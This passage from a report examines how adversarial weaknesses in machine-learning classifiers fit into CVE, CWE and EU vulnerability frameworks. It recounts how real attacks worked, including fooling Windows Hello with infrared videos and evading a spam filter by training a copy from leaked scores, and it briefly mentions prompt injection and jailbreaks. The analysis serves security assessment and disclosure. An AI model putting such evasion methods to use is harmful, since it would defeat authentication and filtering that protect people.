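NVIDIA has an interest in the answer because it supplies AI products, and its article ends by inviting reports of vulnerabilities in them. If models didn't receive identifiers, their suppliers would avoid a good deal of work and some embarrassment. NVIDIA wouldn't avoid all of it, because it also makes software for running models, and it wants identifiers assigned to such software instead.

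The argument is strongest for a general-purpose model that anyone can download. Nobody can say which security policy an error would violate until someone builds a product with the model, so rule 4.1.2 already gives a reason to refuse an identifier. The CVE Program also advises against assigning one where untrusted input could reach a flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no real-world security relevance. For example, a developer shouldn't have to answer for a bird-recognition model that someone connects to a door lock against the model's documentation.

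The comparison with SQL injection is weaker. An application can reliably keep a user's text separate from its database commands, but there is no equally reliable way to separate adversarial images from ordinary ones, and attackers have broken many defences designed to do so. The application can limit queries or ask for a second proof of identity, but those measures work around the model's error without correcting it. Showing that a model applies its parameters as trained also does little to show that it isn't vulnerable, since we call a program with a memory bug vulnerable even though it carries out its instructions as written.

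NVIDIA's second question conflicts with the CVE rules. Rule 4.2.14 assigns one identifier to a flaw that every user of a technology shares, so a flaw need not be specific to one product. Rule 4.2.7 recommends assigning an identifier whether or not a fix is available. Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs to decide whether to assign one based solely on the type of technology, and its examples include artificial intelligence and machine learning. A CNA therefore may not refuse an identifier just because the flaw is in a model, though it may refuse one because an error has no security impact.

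The two positions often lead to the same result. If a face login accepts strangers, both NVIDIA and someone who blamed the model could assign the identifier to the login product. The positions differ when a supplier distributes a model specifically for security work and other companies build it into their products. The model is then a product with a supplier, a version number and users who need to know whether to upgrade. An identifier for the model would reach all of these users, not just those of one application.

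### Guidance still in draft

The CVE Program has been trying to settle such cases. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, the programme formed an AI working group in August 2024. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which governs the programme, show that by 8 January 2025 the group was drafting guidance on AI-related identifiers. Two weeks later, the group told the board about a survey asking members in which specific cases they would assign an identifier. The minutes describe the results as "surprisingly mixed" and give no figures. Even so, disagreement among volunteers working on the question suggests that the general rules were not enough for consistent decisions.

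According to the CVE Board's April minutes, the group planned to review a first draft of a playbook on 12 May 2025. It later expected a draft by 7 July, and presented one to the Board on 1 October. The draft concentrated on flaws that let a model file run hidden code when a program loads it, and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. Adversarial images were not its focus. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models themselves, a view close to NVIDIA's. The Board had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

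Zafran reports that the group suggested early on that prompt injection generally shouldn't get an identifier if it only bypasses detection, but could get one if it leads to a familiar security failure such as the exposure of personal data. Applied to classifiers, the same distinction would separate most spam filters from most face logins. The rules that took effect in August 2026 don't mention adversarial examples, and they mention AI only in the ban on decisions made by technology alone.

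Suppliers also set their own limits on which flaws get CVE identifiers. OpenAI (2025), which is a CNA for its own products, excludes "jailbreaks" and other ways of getting its models to break content policies from its CVE policy, and directs such reports to other channels. It also generally assigns no identifiers for flaws on its own servers. This second exclusion seems to conflict with rule 4.2.3, which bars CNAs from excluding a flaw solely because it is in a cloud service. OpenAI could reply that customers can do nothing about a flaw on its servers, and that the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. Under a policy like this, a classifier that runs only on its supplier's servers would rarely get an identifier, however weak it was, so the absence of one is poor evidence that a product is secure.

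### Definitions in EU law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product with digital elements that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition doesn't refer to a security policy, and it is broad enough to include many weak classifiers. The Act calls a vulnerability "exploitable" if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions, and it forbids manufacturers to put products on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. An assessor working under the Act must therefore assume a realistic attacker, and an adversarial example that requires full access to a secret model may not be enough.

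The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, names adversarial examples in Article 15, which describes them as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. The article requires high-risk AI systems to include measures against them "where appropriate", but it sets no epsilon, attacker or error rate, so it creates a duty to take precautions rather than a test of vulnerability. The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so an ordinary face login is not high-risk on that ground. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025.

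### One classifier in three products

Suppose a company sells a classifier that labels each photograph with the name of an enrolled person or "unknown". An assessor takes 1,000 photographs that the classifier labels correctly, changes their pixel values by up to 8/255, and finds valid witnesses for 600. If the ceiling on attacked error is 50%, the classifier is vulnerable in the research sense. Three other companies have built products with it.

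| Product | What an induced error does | Rule that matters most | Verdict on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo app that sorts pictures into albums | Puts a picture in the wrong album | 4.1.2, security impact | Not vulnerable |
| Mail filter that blocks scams showing famous people | Delivers a scam | 4.1.6, imperfect detection | Normally not vulnerable |
| Phone that unlocks for its owner's face | Lets a stranger in | 4.1.4, physical attacks | Undetermined until someone tests the phone |

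The photo app's user might find a picture of an aunt in the wrong album. Nobody gains access to anything, and the picture is still there. The verdict would need reconsidering if the app automatically shared each album with the person it shows, even though the model and the 600 witnesses would be the same. Someone who could get other people's pictures filed under their own name would then receive them, threatening confidentiality.

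The witnesses are directly relevant to the mail filter because a scammer controls every pixel of the attached picture and gains something by getting it through. But the filter is a form of detection that everyone expects to miss some messages, so a CNA following rule 4.1.6 would normally decline to assign an identifier. If a single pattern added to any picture got every scam through, the exception for fundamentally ineffective techniques might apply. If the filter's maker had promised customers that at most 5% of altered scams would get through, and more did, a CNA could treat the broken promise as the violation of an explicit policy, because the exceptions in rule 4.1.6 are only examples. The operator might reasonably replace the filter in any of these cases, since it could be a poor product even if it had no vulnerability.

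The phone has the clearest policy, which is that only the owner gets in, so the security impact of a stranger unlocking it is obvious. The phone isn't exempt under the rule on physical attacks either, because its login is a security feature meant to tell one physical face from another. The defense that face recognition is imperfect detection is weaker for the phone's maker than the same defense is for the mail filter, because the phone grants access based on the classifier's answer. Suppliers have acknowledged such flaws before. Spring and colleagues mention that Apple fixed one in Face ID by improving its machine-learning models. SANS's *NewsBites* describes another in Microsoft's Azure AI Face Service that allowed an attacker to bypass authentication by spoofing, though it doesn't attribute the flaw to the model.

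Yet the 600 witnesses don't show that this phone is vulnerable. They are image files with tiny changes to pixel values, and a thief has to hold something up to the camera. The phone may also check for depth or movement, and it may demand a passcode after a few failures. The assessor needs a new criterion for the whole product, for example:

> The phone, with its default settings, is vulnerable if an attacker can unlock at least 5 of 100 test phones, each enrolled with a different owner, within the five attempts the phone allows. The attacker has two photographs of each owner, a colour printer and one week.

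If the assessor unlocks 8 of the 100 phones, the phone is vulnerable under this criterion, and a recording of each attempt can serve as a witness. If the assessor unlocks none, the one-sided bound used earlier for random classifiers puts this attack's true success rate below about 3%, provided the 100 owners are a random sample of the phone's users. This is useful evidence about one attack, but a more skilful person with the same printer might still succeed, so whether the phone is vulnerable remains undetermined.

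## Recording adversarial weaknesses in vulnerability catalogues

If the assessor in the last example unlocks eight of the 100 phones, the phone's users need a way to look up the finding. Four public catalogues could each record part of it.

| Catalogue | Keeper | What an entry describes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | MITRE | A type of flaw that many products can share | CWE-1039, on adversarial inputs |
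| CVE | CVE Program | A flaw in a particular product | CVE-2019-20634, on an email filter made by Proofpoint |
| ATLAS | MITRE | A technique for attacking AI systems, or a case study of an attack | AML.CS0008, on the same filter |
| AVID | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | A failure of an AI model or system | AVID-2023-V009, on the same filter |

None of the four is a register of test results. Speakers at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) described CVE as a naming system, which identifies vulnerabilities but doesn't show which to fix first. AVID is small, with 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The survey describes AVID as covering flaws in development but not in deployment, although AVID files the Proofpoint case under deployment.

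### The wording of CWE-1039

MITRE's *CWE-1039* dates from March 2018 and was last revised in April 2026, in CWE version 4.20. It covers products that use machine learning or a similar method to recognise complex inputs, such as images or sound, but do not "properly detect or handle" inputs modified or constructed to make the product detect "a different, incorrect concept".

"Different" suggests the prediction-change definition of an error, and "incorrect" suggests the error-region definition, so an input apparently has to meet both. If someone turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 and the classifier still answers "3", the answer is wrong but not different, so the description doesn't cover it. The title refers to "perturbations", which implies a change to an existing input, but the description also includes inputs that an attacker has built from scratch.

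MITRE doesn't define "properly", and the entry doesn't specify an epsilon, an attacker or an error rate. AutoAttack fools the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's collection on about 18% of test images. Assessors could disagree about whether that is a weakness or a proper result for current technology. MITRE attributes the weakness to too little training data or testing, but this doesn't resolve the disagreement, because attacks also succeed against networks trained and tested specifically to resist them.

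MITRE renamed the entry in April 2025 and changed its description, the only description change listed in the entry's history. The old name began with "Automated Recognition Mechanism", and the new one puts the inadequate handling first. The entry now lists chatbots and language models among the targets, and one of its examples is a "jailbreak", which MITRE equates with prompt injection. People often use the two terms for different things, and neither has to involve a wrong label. MITRE has a separate entry, CWE-1427, for products that fail to neutralise input used in prompts, so two analysts could file the same chatbot flaw under different numbers.

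MITRE lets analysts assign CWE-1039 to a CVE record only after careful review, because the entry is very broad and has no more specific entries beneath it. Analysts should first look for the original mistake behind the flaw and use CWE-1039 if nothing else fits.

That mistake is hard to name for adversarial examples, because a network trained in the standard way contains no obvious slip like the one behind SQL injection. In the notes to *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* (CWE-1446), a category created in April 2026, MITRE acknowledges that it is "still difficult to distinguish common AI/ML related attacks from the underlying weaknesses". It adds that many reported AI vulnerabilities turn out to come from ordinary software weaknesses.

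MITRE prohibits analysts from assigning any category, including CWE-1446, to a CVE record. CWE-1446 contains CWE-1039 and three other entries. In 2020, Spring and colleagues compared CWE with a published list of 11 ways attackers can make machine learning fail. They found that CWE-1039 covered one of them and suggested that CWE needed at least ten more entries. As of 2026, CWE-1039 is still the only entry in the category that an analyst can use for a weak image classifier, because the other three concern generative AI.

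### Conflicting advice on defences

MITRE's suggestions for reducing the weakness include adversarial training, removing less important weights from a network, combining several models, sending uncertain cases to a person, revealing less detail in the output, and transforming inputs before they reach the model. CERT/CC warned in its 2020 note that defences based on preprocessing the data or obscuring the gradient fail against an adversary who knows about them.

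The evidence favours CERT/CC, since adaptive attacks have bypassed several input transformations, including JPEG compression. MITRE doesn't rank its suggestions or state which attacker each would stop. A developer could add an input transformation, consider CWE-1039 dealt with, and release a classifier that is still vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

Revealing less detail is a better suggestion, but it only increases the effort an attack takes, since attacks such as Liu and colleagues' need only labels. Adversarial training appears on both lists, and CERT/CC adds that it makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee that the model resists them. CERT/CC's other recommendation is to add protections around the model, which remain useful even if the model is weak.

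### The three CVE records filed under CWE-1039

In July 2026, only three CVE records carried the number CWE-1039. The *CWE-1039* page in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, has six entries, but three are GitHub's copies of the others. The *CWE-1039* page in a second database, cve.yack.one, lists the same three records.

| Record | Product | What the attacker does | Adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|---|
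| CVE-2023-20071 | Cisco products containing Snort, which inspects network traffic | Sends crafted file-transfer traffic that escapes inspection | No |
| CVE-2025-3578 | AiDex, an application with a chatbot | Uses prompts to list other people's credentials and alter accounts | No |
| CVE-2025-26644 | Windows Hello, Microsoft's face login | Plays an infrared video of the owner to the camera | Only under a broad definition |

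Cisco attributes the Snort problem to a flaw in the module that handles FTP, a protocol for transferring files. Nothing in the record suggests that a trained model or a wrong label was involved, so this appears to be an ordinary software bug. Cisco may have chosen the number because MITRE's description is loose enough to cover any automatic recognition of data.

The AiDex record appeared on 15 April 2025, twelve days after MITRE revised the description, and uses the new name. A user could get the chatbot to reveal credentials and change accounts, which looks more like an access control failure than a recognition error. The record's text describes a logged-in attacker, but its severity rating is calculated for one who needs no privileges, which raises the score.

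Microsoft's one-sentence description of the Windows Hello flaw gives only the old name of CWE-1039 and says that the flaw lets an unauthorised attacker carry out "spoofing". A news report, heise online's *Windows*, notes that Microsoft did not explain how an attacker could pose as someone else. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025) credits three researchers at Nanyang Technological University, whose own paper explains how.

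In *Red Bleed*, Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) played infrared videos of enrolled users' faces to the login's camera on a modified display that cost less than $400. The face-comparison component arguably gave the right answer, since the videos did show the enrolled users. The login as a whole was wrong because it accepted a recording as a person. Its security relied on the assumption that nobody had a display that worked in infrared.

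The video counts as an adversarial example if the term covers any input that an attacker chooses to make a classifier err, provided that the classifier's task includes telling a live face from a recording. A narrower definition, which requires the attacker to start from an original input and stay within a perturbation set around it, excludes the video. Under that definition, a count of CVE records concerning adversarial examples would include none under CWE-1039.

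MITRE updated the entry's examples in April 2026. The entry now has one example, a biometric login that attackers can fool with "adversarial input perturbations". This appears to be the Windows Hello case. If so, MITRE is illustrating the weakness with a case that a supplier classified doubtfully, and later analysts may copy that classification.

### The Proofpoint email filter

A search for CWE-1039 misses a case that fits it better. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, which wrote its spam scores into email headers. An attacker with enough scores could train a copy of the filter's model, study it, and write emails that the real filter would score more favourably. This is a transfer attack in which the leaked scores make the copy easier to train.

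NIST, which runs the database, filed the case under CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison", one of two broader entries above CWE-1039. AVID (2023) labelled it an adversarial example. Proofpoint's own severity rating includes only a slight loss of confidentiality, as if the leaked scores were the flaw. Someone searching the catalogues for classifier evasions would find the case in AVID but could easily miss it in the CVE list.

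Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that every version of the product was affected but disputes how much an attacker could gain. The company says the copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam. The engine that produced it did not look for malware, and Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scores in real time for each recipient. Proofpoint advised customers to stop messages to invalid addresses from triggering replies that exposed the scores, and said they could remove the scores from the headers.

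These points about the product are reasonable, since an error in one engine may not be enough to get an email delivered. But Proofpoint published no test of the whole product alongside them. Frequent updates are also weak evidence of safety, because an attack can still work after a model changes, as Nasr and colleagues' transfer attacks on Magika did.

The records of the Proofpoint case have a similar gap. The CVE description gives delivering malicious emails as the attacker's goal but does not state that any arrived. AVID reports that the researchers bypassed the live system. Neither record gives the number of emails sent, the number delivered or the filter's settings, so the records alone do not establish whether an attacker could defeat a normally configured installation.

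Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, call this the first CVE identifier for a problem caused by a machine-learning model. They compare it with a bypass of Cylance's malware detector, for which CERT/CC published a vulnerability note but nobody assigned a CVE identifier. Proofpoint could fix its problem by no longer exposing its scores, without changing the model. Cattell and Ghosh class the Cylance case as a failure of the model's design, which better training data would not fix. Two cases can't establish a rule, but these are consistent with the CVE system being better suited to flaws that have a clear fix.

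### How many records concern adversarial AI

A search by CWE number is a poor way to count these cases because analysts file similar ones under different numbers. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 with a system of AI agents, in which one part proposes a category and another criticises it. The system classified 1.57% of the records (roughly 2,000) as relevant to AI. About 1.05% of all records were classified as traditional flaws in the software and components that AI products use, and 0.52% (about 670) as adversarial attacks on AI.

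The smaller group includes more than adversarial examples, because Maugeri sorted it using NIST's classification of attacks, which also covers poisoning and attacks on privacy. The figure is also sensitive to mistakes by the agents. If they had wrongly put 0.5% of the 126,000 records unrelated to AI into the adversarial group, these would make up about 630 of the 670.

Even if the true number is much smaller, it would far exceed the three records under CWE-1039. Maugeri calls for more detailed records and for future researchers to read the linked advisories. The Windows Hello case supports this advice, since anyone who read only the CVE description would wrongly conclude that the attack used perturbations.

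Many problems never reach the CVE list. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 security-related discussions on GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and fewer than 0.1% had CVE identifiers. The number of vulnerabilities missing from the list may be lower than the number of discussions without identifiers, because several discussions may concern the same flaw and others may not describe a flaw in a product.

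### Severity scores from 0 to 10

The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. CERT/CC's note on gradient descent, VU#425163, has a base score of 0 because every answer is missing. A reader could easily mistake that score for a finding that the problem is harmless.

Spring and colleagues tried to assign a score under CVSS version 3.1 and arrived at 10.0, the maximum. The table compares their reasoning with the ratings that Microsoft and Proofpoint gave their own products under the same version.

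| Question | Gradient descent (Spring and colleagues) | Windows Hello (Microsoft) | Email filter (Proofpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Network | Local | Network |
| Complexity of the attack | Low | High | High |
| Privileges needed | None | None | None |
| Action needed from a user | None | None | None |
| Can harm spread beyond the flawed component? | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | None | None | Low |
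| Loss of integrity | High | High | None |
| Loss of availability | High | None | None |
| Score | 10.0 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

A CVSS score for a training method mostly reflects which product the scorer has in mind, because the score is based on the "reasonable worst case" and the method can have countless uses. Spring and colleagues chose a car whose autopilot changes lanes and crashes, so loss of availability and the spread of harm both raised the score. They considered the resulting 10.0 probably unreasonable and suspected that the fault lay with CVSS. Under the same metrics, an app that only puts photographs in albums would score 5.3 if a misfiled picture counts as a slight loss of integrity, and 0 if it doesn't count as harm.

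The score for a single product also depends on debatable judgments. Proofpoint counted no loss of integrity, although NIST treats every induced error as an integrity violation. Counting a slight loss would raise the score from 3.7 to 4.8 and the rating from low to medium. Microsoft counted no loss of confidentiality, although someone who signs in as the owner can presumably read the owner's files. Rating that loss as high would raise the score from 5.1 to 6.7. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker with physical access to the device, and changing the access from "local" to "physical" would lower the original 5.1 to 4.2.

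Some newer schemes use different criteria. Spring and colleagues favoured a method now known as Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which produces a priority decision instead of a number. The US cybersecurity agency CISA already adds SSVC assessments to many CVE records. In GCVE's copy of the Windows Hello record, CISA found no known exploitation, judged that attackers could not automate the attack, and rated the technical impact as partial. The AiDex record uses CVSS version 4.0, which has an optional safety field that would suit the car example. INCIBE, the Spanish organisation that wrote the record, left that field undefined.

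None of these schemes has a field for the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds. A face login that accepts one forged face in 50 could get the same rating as one that accepts every one, so a severity score can't replace the error rate in a criterion.

### Reporting flaws outside the CVE system

Security researchers usually report a flaw to the supplier privately and publish after the supplier has had time to fix it. Spring and colleagues observed that researchers in adversarial machine learning tend to publish without warning the supplier first. Hu and colleagues followed the security custom, telling Microsoft and the camera makers on 25 September 2024. Microsoft released its fix on 8 April 2025.

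Cattell and Ghosh argue that this process, known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure, doesn't fit most flaws in models. Users expect a spam filter to make mistakes, so a report of one missed email has little value, and even thousands may only lead to an update of the training data. A report becomes useful when it describes an easy, repeatable way past the filter. Many model flaws are also matters of degree, with no clear line between exploited and not exploited. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, an update can make the error impossible to reproduce.

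They propose a separate process, coordinated flaw disclosure, in which an adjudicator settles disputes between the reporter and the supplier. The adjudicator would judge each report against the model card, a document in which developers describe what a model is for and how well it performs. Without such a standard, a supplier can dismiss a valid report by saying the errors are within the normal range, and a reporter can make a few ordinary mistakes look like a serious flaw. A written criterion with a fixed limit on errors would give the adjudicator a test to apply.

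Cattell and Ghosh themselves expect adversarial examples to be a low priority for most suppliers, partly because JPEG compression or slight blurring often destroys them. That is true only of attacks that don't allow for the compression. Their stronger argument is that attackers often have easier methods. For example, marines got past an AI camera system by hiding in a large box.

*Position* (2024), a later paper on vulnerability disclosure and AI security, also seeks a compromise. It argues that cybersecurity reporting systems are inadequate for AI, that general AI incident reports are inadequate for security, and that a body managing AI security reports could reconcile the two. Any such body would still depend on suppliers to receive and investigate reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI suppliers and found that 36% offered no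 disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks.

A separate process would suit a model that fails its error ceiling but has no product or security policy yet. For a login system or a malware detector, it could make matters worse by splitting the evidence between two records. A shared identifier in both records would reduce that risk.

### A record that another assessor can use

In *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) propose standard contents for AI vulnerability records and a linked "bill of materials" that documents the model. For an adversarial weakness, the record also has to include the parts of the criterion. The table lists these parts for Windows Hello, using Hu and colleagues' paper and Microsoft's advisory. The 5% ceiling is invented, since neither source sets one.

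| Field | Windows Hello | In the CVE record? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and date | CVE-2025-26644, 8 April 2025 | Yes |
| Product and version | Several versions of Windows 10, 11 and Server, for example Windows 11 24H2 before build 26100.3775 | Yes |
| Configuration | Default settings, with "enhanced anti-spoofing" off; face-recognition modules from Dell, HP and Lenovo | No |
| Security policy | Only an enrolled user who is present may sign in | Only implied by "spoofing" |
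| Error | The login accepts a recording as the user | No |
| Attacker | Has the device, an infrared video of the user and a modified display | Partly: local access, high complexity |
| Permitted inputs | Any flat image or video shown to the camera, with no distance limit | No; the wording suggests perturbations |
| Evidence | Attacks on the accounts of 22 volunteers, with the design and code published separately | No |
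| Result | The attack worked on all 22 | No |
| Rule and verdict | Vulnerable if the attack works on more than 5% of users: vulnerable | No |
| Severity | CVSS 5.1, with the answers behind it | Yes |
| Fix | Sign-in now requires a colour camera to see a visible face | Only through a link |
| Retest | Undetermined without a recorded test of the updated version | No |

If the volunteers were a random sample of users, 22 successes out of 22 would mean, with 95% confidence, that more than about 87% of users are vulnerable. The volunteers were not a random sample, but this hardly matters because the result is so far above the ceiling.

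The entry describing the attacker matters more. Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who used a generative model to convert an ordinary colour video to infrared. This attacker succeeded in 97.73% of attempts on the HP module with nine matching pairs of colour and infrared pictures of the victim to train on, but in only 61.25% with one pair. All of these results support a verdict of vulnerable, but a record that gave only the highest rate would overstate what a poorly equipped attacker could do.

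The fix changed the system around the face recogniser. Microsoft now requires a colour camera to see a visible face during sign-in, so users can no longer unlock their devices with their face in the dark. This probably stops the published attack, which already failed when enhanced anti-spoofing made the login use the colour camera as well. The fix doesn't show that the login resists other forgeries, so the updated version needs its own test and dated verdict.

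An assessor can't replay the original witnesses as they could saved image files. Hu and colleagues deleted each volunteer's face registration after the test and agreed to keep the biometric data private, except that of one person who consented to publication. Reproducing the verdict means installing a version of Windows from before the update, enrolling new volunteers, and following the published procedure. The record for a biometric product should therefore describe the procedure in enough detail to produce new witnesses, including how many attempts the assessor may make on each person.
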